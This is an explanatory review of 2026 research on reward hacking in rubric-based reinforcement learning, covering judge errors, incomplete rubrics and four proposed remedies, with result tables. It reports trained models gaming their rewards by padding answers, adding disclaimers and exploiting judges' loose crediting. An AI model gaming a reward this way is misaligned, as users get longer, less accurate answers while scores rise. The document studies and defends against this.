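Rubric training can go wrong because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same criteria but did not affect training.

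Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the last check, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Judge and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
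| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of rejected credits can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose the judge wrongly credits four new criteria in every interval. If the model also learns to meet six criteria properly in an interval, 40% of the new credits are wrong. If it learns to meet only two, 67% are wrong.

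The scores are better evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising, while the panel's score in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36. The model trained with this judge peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the HealthBench score was still 0.316 at step 450.

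Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits into three types:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%):** the criterion requires several things and the answer provides only some of them.
- **Inferred content (34.6%):** the answer never makes the required statement, but the judge treats it as implied.
- **Loose matching (29.4%):** the answer covers the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific claim.

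Both judges made nearly the same mix of errors, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Averaging several judges' verdicts might therefore leave much of the error in place, as it did when every reward model in an ensemble favoured lists.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether a judge's credit depends on the required content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting whatever the criterion required and leaving general remarks in place. The judge GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only general remarks were deleted, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. If a judge gives credit either way, the model earns no extra reward for including the required content, so this error also weakens the learning signal.

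The panel is also an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts each in medicine and science, using macro-F1, an accuracy score that counts passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The answers came from GPT-4 models that had not been trained against any of these judges, so agreement with the experts could be lower on answers that exploit a judge's weaknesses.

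Grading with three strong models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper way to decide when to stop training. They give the rubric to the model being trained, have it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed from the prompt. This gap shrinks as the model learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

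In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine when it was shown the rubric, about twice the highest score that training with GPT-4o-mini achieved when the model could not see the rubric. The untrained model could apparently meet most of the criteria but did not know which points the rubric covered, so this may be what it learned in training.

### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

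With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, training did help the medical model meet more of the rubric. When the panel compared answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated individual qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
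|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Less than 9% was on criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The largest increase was for disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

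Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As the model met more presence criteria, its answers tended to contain more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of false claims did not rise. Conciseness and relevance declined, as Wang and Huang's model of uncovered dimensions would predict, since the rubric gave them little weight. Designers can much more easily list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

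However, the comparison without the rubric also had criteria. Judges were told to consider conciseness and relevance, and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several errors. The result therefore shows that the two sets of instructions lead to different judgments, and patients might value completeness more than these judges did.

Such comparisons also depend on the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of science pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. But both judges mostly preferred the untrained model in medicine and almost always preferred the trained one in writing.

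A better training judge reduces the drop in overall rating but doesn't eliminate it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the overall rating from GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Each setting had only one training run.

### Four remedies

Researchers proposed four remedies between August and October 2026. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varies which criteria count between training steps. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes how the criteria combine. Fan and Yoon make the judge check for evidence and revise the rubric during training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the rubric before training begins.

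| Remedy | Addresses judge error? | Addresses missing criteria? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Indirectly | No | A stronger model judge |
| Protocol-level rubrics | No | Partly | Physician-written criteria, applied by a model judge |
| MetaRubric | Yes | Partly | Expert labels on one benchmark, model judges on the others |
| RubricArmor | Partly, through clearer criteria | Yes | Benchmark pairs with a known better answer, and a model judge |

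### Dropping criteria at random

Many rubrics contain the same general criteria, such as "well-organized". A model that learns a template to satisfy one of these criteria can earn reward on every prompt whose rubric includes it. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore remove a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to the same prompt lose the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

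Randomly removing criteria reduces every answer's lead over its group by the same proportion on average, and GRPO's rescaling largely cancels that change. The remaining effect is noise, which is greatest for answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose two answers are each 4 points above their group's average, one because of a single criterion worth 4 points and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If every criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 points, but their standard deviations are 2 and 1. This noise could slow the learning of shortcuts that satisfy one criterion, though Yang, Guo and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

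They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, to check the results on separate benchmarks. These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, where "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: best score | Medicine: late score | Science: best score | Science: late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
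| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the best score but reduced the decline that followed. At the 50% rate, it also reduced the share of criteria that only the training judge credited, from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science, so most of the wrong credits remained. If a stronger judge can check the model occasionally during training, saving the model when its score is highest would work better than dropout, especially in science, where the best score without dropout is ten points above the late score with it.

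If several criteria express the same requirement, dropping one changes little. With three such criteria and a 50% dropout rate, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the whole requirement disappears about half the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues report scores late in training that are 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with ordinary dropout.

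These differences may be partly chance, because nearly every setting had only one training run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, where two runs with ordinary 50% dropout had late scores of 26.2% and 23.1%. The run without dropout scored 23.2%, so dropout clearly helped in the first run but not in the second. The two block-dropout runs scored 25.9% and 25.1%, between the two ordinary dropout runs.

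### Making criteria count together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a missing decision by adding easy extras, as in the fever example. Before any training, the researchers edited 300 medical answers and measured how the weighted-sum reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

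Their *protocol-level rubrics* divide the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. In clinical triage, for example, the stages are ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding what happens next. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a *failure clause*, which cancels that credit if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. These clauses can cover some problems that the original criteria leave out.

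Suppose three criteria, each with a weight of 2, form a group that contributes 6 points if all three are met and 0 otherwise. If the model meets each of the first two half the time, independently, then going from never meeting the third to always meeting it raises the group's expected contribution by 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 points. If the model already meets the first two every time, the gain is 6 points. In a weighted sum the gain is 2 points in both cases, so the incentive to finish a nearly complete group is weaker.

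The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with several rewards and compared them. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which are similar to those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
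|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Protocol-level rubric, one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum caused part of the loss. A single overall score for the whole list did about as well as the protocol-level rubric, so requiring every criterion in a group to hold was not essential. In science, however, changing only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2 points, while the protocol-level rubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5.

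Putting all the criteria into one group weakened the learning signal. In about two-thirds of cases, all the answers to a prompt received the same reward, so GRPO got no learning signal from them.

Even with the best of these rewards, the trained model scored far lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. The reward still sums the groups' scores, so a model can increase it by writing more. Answers under the protocol-level rubric averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. A model trained to imitate answers released with the rubrics scored 66.3 on appropriateness, with coverage similar to that of the model trained on the protocol-level rubric. The imitation-trained model's MedQA score fell more, but it did better at medical advice than the models trained on any of the rubric rewards tested.

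### Changing the criteria

Fan and Yoon address judge error by having the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the available evidence supports it. The credit for each criterion is the lowest of its three scores. Separate scores for relevance, coherence and conciseness reduce the reward for padded or rambling answers. These scores cover some of the qualities that declined in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. The model being trained can also earn reward if a small language model can answer factual questions from its response.

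At intervals during training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often fails. It also rewrites vague criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". Each revision must improve agreement with stronger judges and keep the original requirement, so rewriting clarifies the rubric but can't add a requirement its writers forgot.

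Some of the evidence comes from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with expert answers. With the full method, Qwen3-4B answered 78.4% correctly, compared with 72.4% after GRPO with a fixed rubric and judge. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 76.8% and 70.0%. But other training algorithms without these changes reached 76.6% for both models, so much of the gain over GRPO may have little to do with rubrics. Each result comes from a single training run.

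Retraining Qwen3-4B from the start with the final revised rubric, now kept fixed, raised its score on difficult HealthBench cases only from 8.83 to 9.04. The full method, which revises the rubric during training, reached 13.02, and GRPO with the original rubric reached 10.56. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions matched the model's errors at each stage, so criteria that were useful late in training may have been less useful earlier.

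Yang, Zhang and colleagues instead look for missing or vague criteria before training. One language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in the current rubric, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A second model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric. The method accepts a revision only if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model finds the valid criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

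On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the initial ones. Writing an actual bad answer mattered, because only asking a model to describe possible defects raised accuracy to just 71.7%. Training with the repaired rubrics also produced the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.3%, compared with 18.2% for the initial rubrics and 22.8% for the best competing method. These are final scores, so they do not show whether the model began to exploit the repaired rubrics during training.

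### Do more criteria help?

Adding criteria to a rubric doesn't necessarily add requirements. Yang, Guo and colleagues show a rubric with 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, an elbow injury. Their method sorts the criteria by wording into only five groups. Several require the same age range in different forms. Others require the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a separate section on the upper age limit and a numbered list of anatomical factors, while two more reward a brief, focused answer. A weighted sum counts repeated requirements several times, so here they can easily outweigh brevity.

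Each extra criterion also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. At the rate Mahmoud and colleagues found in their medical test, GPT-4o-mini would wrongly credit about three criteria in a 30-item rubric even before training.

The dropout experiments varied how many criteria counted at each training step. The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, and removing 20% to 50% of them at each step did not lower the 8-billion-parameter model's score late in training. Removing 60% lowered it by 0.5 points, possibly because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of the goal, but that difference is small for single runs. Dropout differs from writing a shorter rubric because every criterion still counts at some steps.

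In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, rubrics became more accurate while barely getting longer. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement must have come from better criteria.

Finer distinctions can also be uninformative. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. People had already marked the safer or better answer in each pair. For each rule, they calculated the *entropy* of the ratings,

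H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the share of answers that received rating z. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy picked the preferred answer less often, with a correlation of −0.93 across the ten rules. The more varied ratings apparently contained more noise. *ENCORE* therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to e^(−H/2), so a rule whose entropy is 1 higher than another's gets about 61% of its weight.

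This pattern does not always hold. Suppose a rule rates the better answer 2 and the worse answer 1 in half the pairs, and 4 and 3 in the rest. All four ratings are equally common, so entropy is as high as it can be, yet the rule is always right. A rule that gives every answer the same rating provides no information, but would receive the largest weight because its entropy is zero. *ENCORE* includes a proof that learned weights stay near zero for high-entropy rules, but the proof assumes that those rules do not rate better answers higher.
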